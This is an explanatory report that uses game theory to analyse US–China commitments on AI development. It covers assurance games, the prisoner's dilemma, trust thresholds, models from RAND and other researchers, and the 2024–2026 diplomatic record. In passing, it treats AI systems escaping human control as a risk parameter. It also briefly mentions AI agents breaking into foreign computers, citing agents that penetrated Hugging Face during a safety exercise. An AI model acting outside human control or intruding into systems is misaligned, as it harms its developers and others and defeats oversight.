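# Misjudging a rival's payoffs in US–China AI commitments

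## What does it mean to misjudge a rival's payoffs?

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a payoff is a number for how much a party values one outcome relative to the others. To misjudge a rival's payoffs is to be wrong about what the rival wants or how much it wants it. The mistake does the most harm when nobody can enforce agreements between the parties, and governments are the standard example. No court could compel the United States or China to keep a promise about weapons or artificial intelligence (AI), so each has to guess what the other would do, largely from what it thinks the other wants.

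Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American or Chinese. Some researchers fear that competition between the two countries will end in loss of control, where an advanced AI system acts outside human control and harms both its developer and the rival. Under many proposals for avoiding this, the two governments would hold back together. Such a bargain can fail because one side prefers to cheat, but it can also fail when both sides prefer to keep it, if either is convinced that the other prefers to cheat.

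### One pledge and four outcomes

Suppose that the two governments agree on a pledge: neither will allow anyone to train an AI model above a set level of capability without safeguards that both have accepted. Each government can then keep the pledge (game theorists say "comply" or "cooperate") or break it ("defect"). That makes four possible outcomes for each side. Their usual letters come from laboratory research on cooperation in the 1960s, and stand for reward, temptation, punishment and the "sucker's payoff":

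- R is the payoff when both keep the pledge.
- T is the payoff from breaking a pledge that the rival keeps.
- P is the payoff when both break it.
- S is the payoff from keeping a pledge that the rival breaks.

Let R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0 for both governments. In each cell of the table below, the first number is Washington's payoff and the second is Beijing's.

| | Beijing keeps the pledge | Beijing breaks the pledge |
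|---|---|---|
| Washington keeps the pledge | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Washington breaks the pledge | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Washington expects Beijing to keep the pledge, it compares a payoff of 4 for keeping it with 3 for breaking it, and keeps it. If it expects Beijing to break the pledge, it compares 0 for keeping it with 2 for breaking it, and breaks it. Beijing reasons in the same way. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to comply if the other complies and to defect if the other defects. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, meaning that neither side could do better by changing course alone. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

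If T rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, a government that expects its rival to keep the pledge compares 5 with 4 and breaks it. One that expects a breach compares 2 with 0 and also breaks it. Each government's decision no longer depends on what it expects its rival to do, so both break the pledge and get 2, though both would prefer the 4 they would get by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It differs from the assurance game only in T, the value a government puts on getting ahead while the other holds back.

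A third ranking, which game theorists call deadlock, swaps R and P in the prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual restraint is worth 2 and a mutual race 4. A government with this ranking prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, which leaves nothing to negotiate. It might rank the outcomes this way if it felt sure of winning the race or thought the safeguards would cripple its industry.

| Game | T | R | P | S | If the rival keeps the pledge | If the rival breaks it |
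|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Keep (4 against 3) | Break (2 against 0) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Break (5 against 4) | Break (2 against 0) |
| Deadlock | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Break (5 against 2) | Break (4 against 0) |

A defecting type is a government with prisoner's dilemma or deadlock payoffs, which defects whatever it expects its rival to do. An assurance type is a government with the payoffs in the top row. The two kinds of defecting type require different diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides gain from an agreement with inspections and penalties strong enough to bring T below R. In a deadlock, no inspection regime helps, because the government values the race more than the agreement that inspections would protect.

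The numbers are illustrative. So far only their order has mattered, but their size will also matter once a government is unsure what its rival will do and has to weigh the odds. Formal models of an AI race differ on which order is right.

### Fear without greed

The assurance reading of arms rivalry draws most on political scientist Robert Jervis's article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Jervis used Rousseau's story of hunters who have surrounded a stag. They all eat well if everyone stays in place, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the stag escapes. No hunter prefers the rabbit, yet any of them may chase it if he suspects another is about to. On this account, states that want nothing from each other except safety can arm against each other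 indefinitely.

Jervis did not claim that every rivalry has this form; he also used the prisoner's dilemma and accepted that some states are aggressive. He listed conditions that make cooperation more likely, which in the notation above are a higher R, a higher S, a lower T, a lower P, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. The first four are a government's own payoffs, but it forms the expectation largely by estimating the other side's payoffs.

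### How a government can overrate its rival's wish to defect

Suppose both governments are in fact assurance types, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and Washington has to estimate Beijing's payoffs. The example works equally well with the two governments swapped. Three mistakes would make Beijing look more inclined to break the pledge than it is.

Washington may overrate what Beijing would gain from a lead in AI. Perhaps American officials assume Beijing expects a lead to settle the military balance, when Beijing expects it to bring a modest commercial benefit and a frightened opponent. They would then read a T of 3 as a 5 and mistake a partner for a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

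Washington may instead underrate what Beijing gains from mutual restraint, such as time to make its systems safe or relief from the cost of keeping up. If American officials put Beijing's payoff from mutual restraint (R) at 2.5 instead of 4, Beijing again seems bound to defect, since it would get 3 by defecting while the US holds back. If they put R at 1, below the value of a mutual race, Beijing seems to be in deadlock, and even opening talks looks pointless.

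The remaining mistake is to underrate how much Beijing fears a mutual race, which means setting its P too high. If American officials put Beijing's P at 3.5 instead of 2, Beijing would still appear willing to keep a pledge that it trusted Washington to keep, because 4 still exceeds 3. But it would appear to lose 3.5 by trusting wrongly, rather than the true figure of 2, and to gain only 1 by matching Washington's restraint. Washington would therefore expect Beijing to abandon the pledge if it had even a slight doubt about Washington's restraint. Beijing would seem to prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint only if Washington estimated its P above 4.

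These mistakes are worth separating because different evidence would correct them. Chinese views on the military value of AI are evidence about T, while Chinese officials' beliefs about accidents are mainly evidence about P. A government could be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

Whichever mistake Washington makes, the result can be the same. Washington expects Beijing to break the pledge, in which case keeping it would give Washington 0 and breaking it would give 2, so Washington breaks it. Beijing would have kept the pledge, but now breaks it too. Each side gets 2, when both would have got 4 by keeping the pledge. The psychologist Scott Plous used the term "perceptual dilemma" for the case where both sides make this error at once, each wanting restraint but believing that the other wants a one-sided advantage.

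The opposite error is just as possible. If Beijing's T is really 5 but Washington thinks it is 3, Washington keeps the pledge alone and receives 0, the lowest payoff in the table. With these numbers, both errors reduce Washington's payoff by 2. Misplaced trust gives it 0 instead of 2, and misplaced suspicion gives it 2 instead of 4 once Beijing has answered in kind. The arithmetic doesn't favour trust or suspicion as a general policy, because the better choice depends on the rival's actual payoffs.

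### Errors about capability and errors of detection

A government can also be wrong about what its rival can do. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official of the US National Security Council, said in remarks reported by VOA that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both statements are about capability. Even if one is right, it doesn't settle whether Beijing would keep a pledge, because a country that is far behind may want a truce or may want to cheat to catch up.

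Judgements about a rival's capabilities and its payoffs affect each other. McGuire's point is partly about payoffs, since a government that thinks it can win has more to gain from racing. An American who overrates China's laboratories may therefore also overrate how much China wants to race. But someone who knew everything about China's data centres could still be wrong about what the Chinese leadership wants to do with them.

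Failing to detect a breach is a separate problem. A rival might secretly train a forbidden model or under-report what a permitted one can do, and the remedy is better inspection. Inspection does not by itself correct a mistaken view of payoffs, because a government that is certain it will be cheated may never sign, and then there is nothing to inspect. But it can help indirectly: if Beijing knows that Washington would discover a breach within weeks and respond, the lead from cheating lasts only weeks, and T falls for any government that reasons clearly.

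### What the two governments have agreed on AI

The pledge used above is imaginary. The real record is short, and most of it dates from 2026.

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the delegations issued no joint statement. They held no second round while Biden was in office. Biden and Xi did produce one shared position, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It included no means of inspection and covered only one military use of AI, not the building of AI models.

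Talks resumed under President Donald Trump. After his state visit to Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The article also described both governments' worry that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. Assessments of the visit were unenthusiastic. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, saw no major breakthroughs in science and technology. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also touched on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, has only one sentence on the AI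 discussions, although its headline is about them.

Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced both in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI, though researchers usually reserve it for systems far beyond human ability. According to Mint, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, and said of the term only that it respected the American wording. The two governments' public accounts therefore match on these two items.

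Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into computers in the other country. Such a break-in is plausible, since nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise earlier in the year. If something similar reached a Chinese network, Beijing could easily mistake an accident for an attack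 and draw conclusions about American aims from an event nobody in Washington had chosen. A working channel might prevent that particular misreading.

Bessent, the lead American official in the dialogue, described its purpose in similar terms in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. The Treasury released the text that day, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarised it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* quotes him as saying that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries,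 whose interests "will not always coincide".

The White House had promised the next exchange by November. On the public evidence, it met that deadline only in the loosest sense, by counting a conversation between the two presidents as an exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and the Korea Times had interpreted the deadline as a reference to that meeting. But press reports of what they said about AI do not mention a separate session in which officials compared testing methods, as Bessent had forecast they would.

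The content of that conversation is also hard to establish. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Xi spoke more generally, calling for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on the technology. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026) in the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

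Meanwhile, the competition continued. At the time of the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, which leads the dialogue for the US side, had written the rule with the National Security Council.

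McGuire thought that the modest results of September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also speaking to VOA, said the dialogue could realistically aim to discuss how each country sees the risks of advanced AI. In this report's terms, that discussion would largely be about P, and it could be useful even if it bound neither country.

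As of the Shenzhen summit, though, nothing in the record limits AI development in either country. The nuclear statement and the reported military understanding cover how armed forces use AI, while the dialogue and the incident channel cover what the governments tell each other. Both governments could honour all of these commitments and still train any model, with any safeguards or none.

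## Is an AI pledge really an assurance game?

Nobody has measured what either leadership would gain or lose by limiting AI development, so Washington's view of Beijing's payoffs can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers instead make assumptions about the benefits and harms a race could bring, and use models to work out how a government would rank the four outcomes. In most of these models, mutual restraint (R) is better for a government than a mutual race (P). The models differ on whether a government would do better still by breaking the pledge while its rival kept it (T). If T exceeds R, the pledge is a prisoner's dilemma, and a government is right to expect its rival to cheat.

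### The argument that a race defeats itself

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military value. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied a month later in *The Manhattan Trap*, using "superintelligence" in the researchers' stricter sense, not Trump's. For the sake of argument, they accepted the two assumptions behind calls to race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. They argued that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

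Racing for a decisive advantage in AI could start a war, because a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip plants first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that it hopes won't escalate. The state that builds the winning system could also lose control of it. A system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would threaten its builder too, and a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even a well-controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, which weakens the case for America racing to defend democracy.

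Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, but their payoff table fits that conclusion only if the column player's payoff comes first, contrary to the usual convention. The table gives 10,10 for mutual cooperation, 1,1 for mutual defection, 2,0 when the row player cooperates and the column player defects, and 0,2 for the reverse. If the row player's payoff came first, a state facing a defector would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation would always be best and trust would be irrelevant. Reading the column player's payoff first gives R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

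The numbers are illustrative, and the argument has a gap. The three dangers make a good case that a mutual race is worse than mutual restraint, but that is equally true in a prisoner's dilemma. An assurance game also requires that racing alone be worse than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think a "non-negligible" danger is enough to meet this requirement, yet a state might accept a real chance of disaster for a large enough prize. Their argument depends mostly on their assumption about survival, since a state that wants only safety gains little by dominating a rival that has already stood down. But Washington and Beijing each doubt that the other wants only safety.

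One of their examples shows how much the decision depends on whether the United States expects China to hold back. Suppose the United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers that outcome just as catastrophic whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore builds. If it had the same fears but put the chance of China building at 5%, it would hold back.

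### When the prize outweighs the danger

Formal work on the question goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, competing teams decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the risk of disaster depends on the teams' abilities, their hostility to each other and what they know of each other's progress. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, thought this left out why countries invest in a race. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, compares the rewards of coming first with the risks of hurrying.

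Two identical countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, war or loss of control.

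A country whose rival stays at the baseline can therefore raise its own chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x by accelerating. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game, which the authors call a coordination game, if c is the larger. Suppose that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the extra chance of winning is worth 2. With c = 1, a country gets 7 by accelerating alone and 6 from mutual restraint, so it accelerates. With c = 3 it gets 5 by accelerating alone and still gets 6 from mutual restraint, so it holds back if it expects its rival to do the same. If the rival accelerates, the country should accelerate too whatever the value of c, because it will pay c anyway.

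Despite the report's title, the algebra allows either game. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until the two countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. This is a judgement about the likely sizes of A, B and c, none of which they estimate.

They also let countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, earning returns from lesser AI in the meantime. Restraint can then survive even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. This is more likely if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, if both countries earn more in the interim by going steadily than by both accelerating, and if each can see and punish the other's breach. So two governments with identical fears may see different games because one expects AGI next year and the other in twenty years. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General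 Intelligence*, also published by RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks in the same way, so neither can misjudge the other's payoffs. If two such countries race, either the temptation to race is real or they have failed to settle on an outcome that each knows the other would prefer. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the features that later work could add.

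### How much fear restraint requires

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad loss of control would have to be before a self-interested state chose to hold back. Their paper, dated May 2026, is a preprint that has not been through peer review. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anyone can check the mathematics, though, and it depends on only a few quantities:

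- The capability gap is the lead that one country (the "frontrunner") has over the other (the "laggard").
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which both countries bear. If C = 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had not let this cost exceed the value of winning.
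- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. When it is low, a small lead or a little corner-cutting goes a long way towards deciding the race.
- s is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The last figure implies a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing country wins. It is based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The choice is defensible, but a government may estimate the risk very differently.

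The word "pause" is also slightly misleading. In this model, two countries that pause keep building with maximum care, and one still wins by finishing first. The pledge is closer to a joint safety standard than to a ban.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable countries, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has an even chance of a safe win if both pause, so R = 0.5. A country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but its win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C because it loses control 15% of the time. It therefore gains by breaking the pledge alone if 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) is more than 0.5, which holds when C is below about 1.59.

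If the rival races, a country that also races gets 0.425 − 0.15C, because it has half the chance of winning and faces the full 15% risk whoever wins. If it pauses instead, it wins safely about 18% of the time and otherwise depends on its rival's carelessly built system, so it gets roughly 0.18 − 0.12C. Because pausing reduces the danger only a little but greatly lowers the chance of winning, it is the better reply only when C exceeds about 8.86.

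For equally capable countries the general formulas, with b = (1 − s)/σ, are:

Lower threshold: C = W(1 − e^(−b)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

Upper threshold: C = sW(e^b − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

Below the lower threshold racing is best whatever the rival does, and above the upper one pausing is. Between them each country should do what it expects the other to do, so trust decides the outcome. The authors also drew charts for a higher σ and for a smaller winner's advantage, and for equally capable countries the formulas give these values:

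| Setting | Racing is best regardless if C is below | Pausing is best regardless if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Both changes make restraint easier. A smaller winner's advantage lowers the temptation to cheat and the harm from being cheated. The effect of σ is harder to interpret. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, yet in their equations one of the two countries always succeeds, and a higher σ reduces the speed that a country gains by cutting corners.

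The RAND model has no upper threshold. Both countries bear all of c as soon as either accelerates, so neither can make itself safer by holding back alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins, and a careful country averts it by winning.

The paper sorts the possible results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both countries pause. In Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. A change in the capability gap can move two countries from one world to another even if their fears stay the same. The table applies the paper's formulas to two countries that both have C = 2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

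| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both act alike | Frontrunner's best choice | Laggard's best choice | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Match the rival | Match the rival | Trust |
| 73% | Match the rival | Race regardless | Preemption |
| 88% | Pause regardless | Race regardless | Subversion |

A country that is behind has more to gain from cutting corners, because it would probably lose a race in which both sides were careful. In the middle row, the frontrunner would honour a pledge if the laggard did, but the laggard would break it even if the frontrunner honoured it, so both race. The frontrunner is then right to distrust its rival, even though the two countries fear loss of control equally. Bessent's view that China is years behind in chips is therefore less reassuring than it may sound, if Beijing shares it.

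### One wrong belief about the rival's fear

Roussel and colleagues observe that governments act on perceived costs, and argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several governments founded afterwards. Most of this evidence concerns researchers, the American public and Western governments, and none of it gives a value of C for the Chinese or US government. Later sections cover what the two governments have said about AI risk.

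In the model, though, C is a single objective number, and the authors leave differing beliefs to future work. The calculation below therefore extends their model and is not one of their results.

Suppose both governments hold C = 3, again with equal capability, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Washington mistakenly believes that Beijing holds C = 1, perhaps because it thinks Chinese leaders regard talk of losing control of AI as a Western preoccupation. Its other beliefs about Beijing are correct.

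| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each government's actual payoffs (C = 3) | 0.327 | 0.500 | −0.025 | −0.185 | Assurance game |
| Beijing's payoffs as Washington sees them (C = 1) | 0.572 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.060 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Washington estimates that if it pauses, Beijing gets 0.572 from racing and 0.500 from pausing, and that if it races, Beijing gets 0.275 from racing and 0.060 from pausing. It concludes that Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington therefore races too, because its own payoff is −0.025 in a mutual race and −0.185 if it pauses alone. Beijing would have paused if it had expected Washington to pause, but it now does better by racing as well. Each government ends up with −0.025, although a mutual pause would have been stable and given each 0.500.

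In the earlier, simpler examples, Washington misjudged one payoff at a time. Here a single mistaken belief raises its estimates of T, P and S together, because the danger is present whenever either country races. Beijing's beliefs about accidents are therefore evidence about T as well as P, since a country that fears losing control of its own system values winning alone less.

Washington also loses if it makes the reverse error. If Beijing really holds C = 1 and Washington thinks it holds 3, Washington pauses alone and gets −0.185 instead of −0.025. With these numbers, Washington loses about three times as much from misplaced suspicion as from misplaced trust, whereas the two losses are equal with the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 used earlier. The next section works out the trust threshold, which is the lowest chance that the other side will comply at which complying is still worthwhile.

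### How accumulated risk can hide in a deadlock

A government could also misread its rival by counting the profit from each step in a race and forgetting the danger that builds up. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) show how large this mistake can be. In the experiment, participants recruited online played in pairs as rival technology companies. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

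In the notation used here, T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. These payoffs make each round a deadlock, so anyone looking only at individual rounds would see nothing to negotiate.

But a race lasted nine rounds on average, and Unsafe play also moved a player forward 1.5 steps a round, compared with 1 for Safe play. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, compared with 68 each if both always chose Unsafe, before accounting for the risk of a setback.

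The next table gives the expected totals when each player sticks to one choice. The row for 30% comes from the same formulas, although nobody played under that condition.

| Maximum risk of a setback | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
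| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

The deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, and an assurance game above roughly 51%, even though the payoffs for each round stay the same. An American analyst could therefore mistake another game for a deadlock by counting what Beijing gains from each advance in AI but leaving out what Chinese leaders think might go wrong at the end. A Chinese analyst could make the same mistake about American payoffs.

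The result is less encouraging when players can mix safe and unsafe choices. Someone who plays Unsafe once and then copies a consistently Safe opponent finishes half a step ahead and wins with hardly any risk. Fernández Domingos and Han show that this strategy makes unconditional safety unstable at all three risk levels. A pledge may therefore look like an assurance game when the only options are full compliance and full breach, but still reward a small early breach.

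In the experiment, the setback hurts only a player who wins or ties, whereas a runaway superintelligence would also hurt the country that came second. At a maximum risk of 90%, the experiment's stable strategy is to begin with Safe and then copy the opponent, partly because a player can benefit from falling slightly behind and letting the other take the gamble.

The participants' choices did not closely follow the arithmetic either. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, 64% of choices were Unsafe at the lowest risk level and 56% at both of the others. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% risk than at 60%, but they didn't find it. In a later exploratory analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. When a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had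 just played Unsafe. This finding cannot establish cause, and governments may behave differently from online volunteers playing for a few pounds. Still, it fits the idea that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the size of the danger.

### What the pledge forbids

In the models of superpower rivalry, whether an AI pledge is an assurance game depends largely on how likely and how bad loss of control would be, and on how much the winner would gain over the loser. Each government makes its own estimates of these, so Washington may be in one game and Beijing in another. The answer also depends on what the pledge forbids, and the models differ on this more than their shared terms suggest. Abraham and colleagues model a pledge to develop AI more slowly, and Roussel and colleagues model a pledge to develop it carefully. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not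 a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers an outright ban on building superintelligence.

The post is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%", because a country that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it. In the post's calculation, the threshold depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good victory is, because breaking the ban alone brings one or the other. If disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good, the ban is an assurance game once the risk of disaster exceeds 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

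How much a country would suffer by losing the race doesn't affect these figures, because nobody loses while both keep the ban, and a government that breaks it alone doesn't expect to lose. Ash's worry is still serious, but it concerns S. It gives a government a reason to demand more confidence in its rival before complying, but doesn't show that the rival is tempted to cheat. Under a pledge to build carefully, someone loses even if everyone complies, so the fear of losing does add to the temptation, which is why a larger W raises the thresholds in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

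The post's author concedes that a deadlock is possible if the risk is very low and losing is less bad than winning is good, or if one side is the favourite to win. One commenter objects that leaders are individuals as well as servants of the state, and that an ageing leader might gamble on superintelligence to live longer. The author doubts that government decision-makers currently think this way.

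The type of pledge can change which game the governments are in. Take the earlier case of equal capability, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, and assume that each government values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, the same as an even chance of a safe win. A country that breaks a ban has no competitor, so it wins for certain and expects 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55, which is more than the 0.5 it gets by keeping the ban. A country that breaks a pledge to build carefully wins only 82% of the time and expects about 0.45, so it is better off keeping that pledge if its rival does. With the same fears, the two governments would be in a prisoner's dilemma over a ban and an assurance game over a safety standard. If they valued a world without superintelligence somewhat more highly, both pledges would be assurance games.

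Other pledges fit the models even less well. Either government would seem to gain little by letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch while the other refrained, so the Lima statement of 2024 probably had a low T from the beginning. Autonomous drones are closer to ordinary arms control, since an advantage in drones is worth having and a malfunction is unlikely to destroy the country that deployed them. Katzke and Futerman limit their optimism to superintelligence. They expect a treaty on AI in general to fail because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones, and they suggest separate agreements for drones, cyberwarfare and biological weapons. If either government cheated on a drone agreement, that would be weak evidence of how it would treat a pledge on superintelligence.

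## What happens when one side wrongly expects the other to defect?

An assurance type keeps a pledge only if it is confident enough that its rival will keep it too. The confidence it needs can be calculated from its own payoffs.

### How much doubt a pledge can survive

Let p be the probability, in Washington's judgement, that Beijing will keep the pledge. If Washington keeps it, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. If it breaks it, it gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Keeping the pledge is therefore the better choice when

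pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

which rearranges to

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. P − S is what Washington loses by trusting a rival that cheats, and R − T is what it loses by cheating a rival that would have complied. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. Washington therefore does better by keeping the pledge at p = 0.7 (2.8 versus 2.7 for breaking it) but by breaking it at p = 0.6 (2.6 versus 2.4 for keeping it).

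If only a defecting type would break the pledge, an assurance type keeps it as long as it puts the chance that its rival is a defecting type at one third or less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) derive the same cutoff in different notation in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a survey of economic theories of conflict. This cutoff means that Washington can break the pledge without concluding that Beijing is hostile. An American president with these payoffs who sees a 60% chance that Beijing is a willing partner should still break the pledge, because the remaining 40% doubt is more than one third.

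With other payoffs, a government can doubt its rival far more and still keep the pledge. The numbers that Katzke and Futerman chose for a race to superintelligence (R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0) give a threshold of 1/(8 + 1), or one ninth. A government with those payoffs would keep the pledge even if it thought the odds were seven to one that its rival would break it. Fear of a race lowers the threshold by reducing both T, so that cheating a faithful partner gains little, and P, so that joining a race already under way is hardly better than staying out.

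Roussel and colleagues' model shows the same effect with a single measure of fear, C, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence. They didn't calculate trust thresholds, but the thresholds follow from their payoffs for two equally capable countries (with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, as before).

| Payoffs | Confidence needed to keep the pledge | Doubt that the pledge can survive |
|---|---|---|
| R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0 | 67% | 33% |
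| Katzke and Futerman | 11% | 89% |
| Roussel and colleagues, C = 2 | 79% | 21% |
| Roussel and colleagues, C = 3 | 48% | 52% |
| Roussel and colleagues, C = 5 | 20% | 80% |

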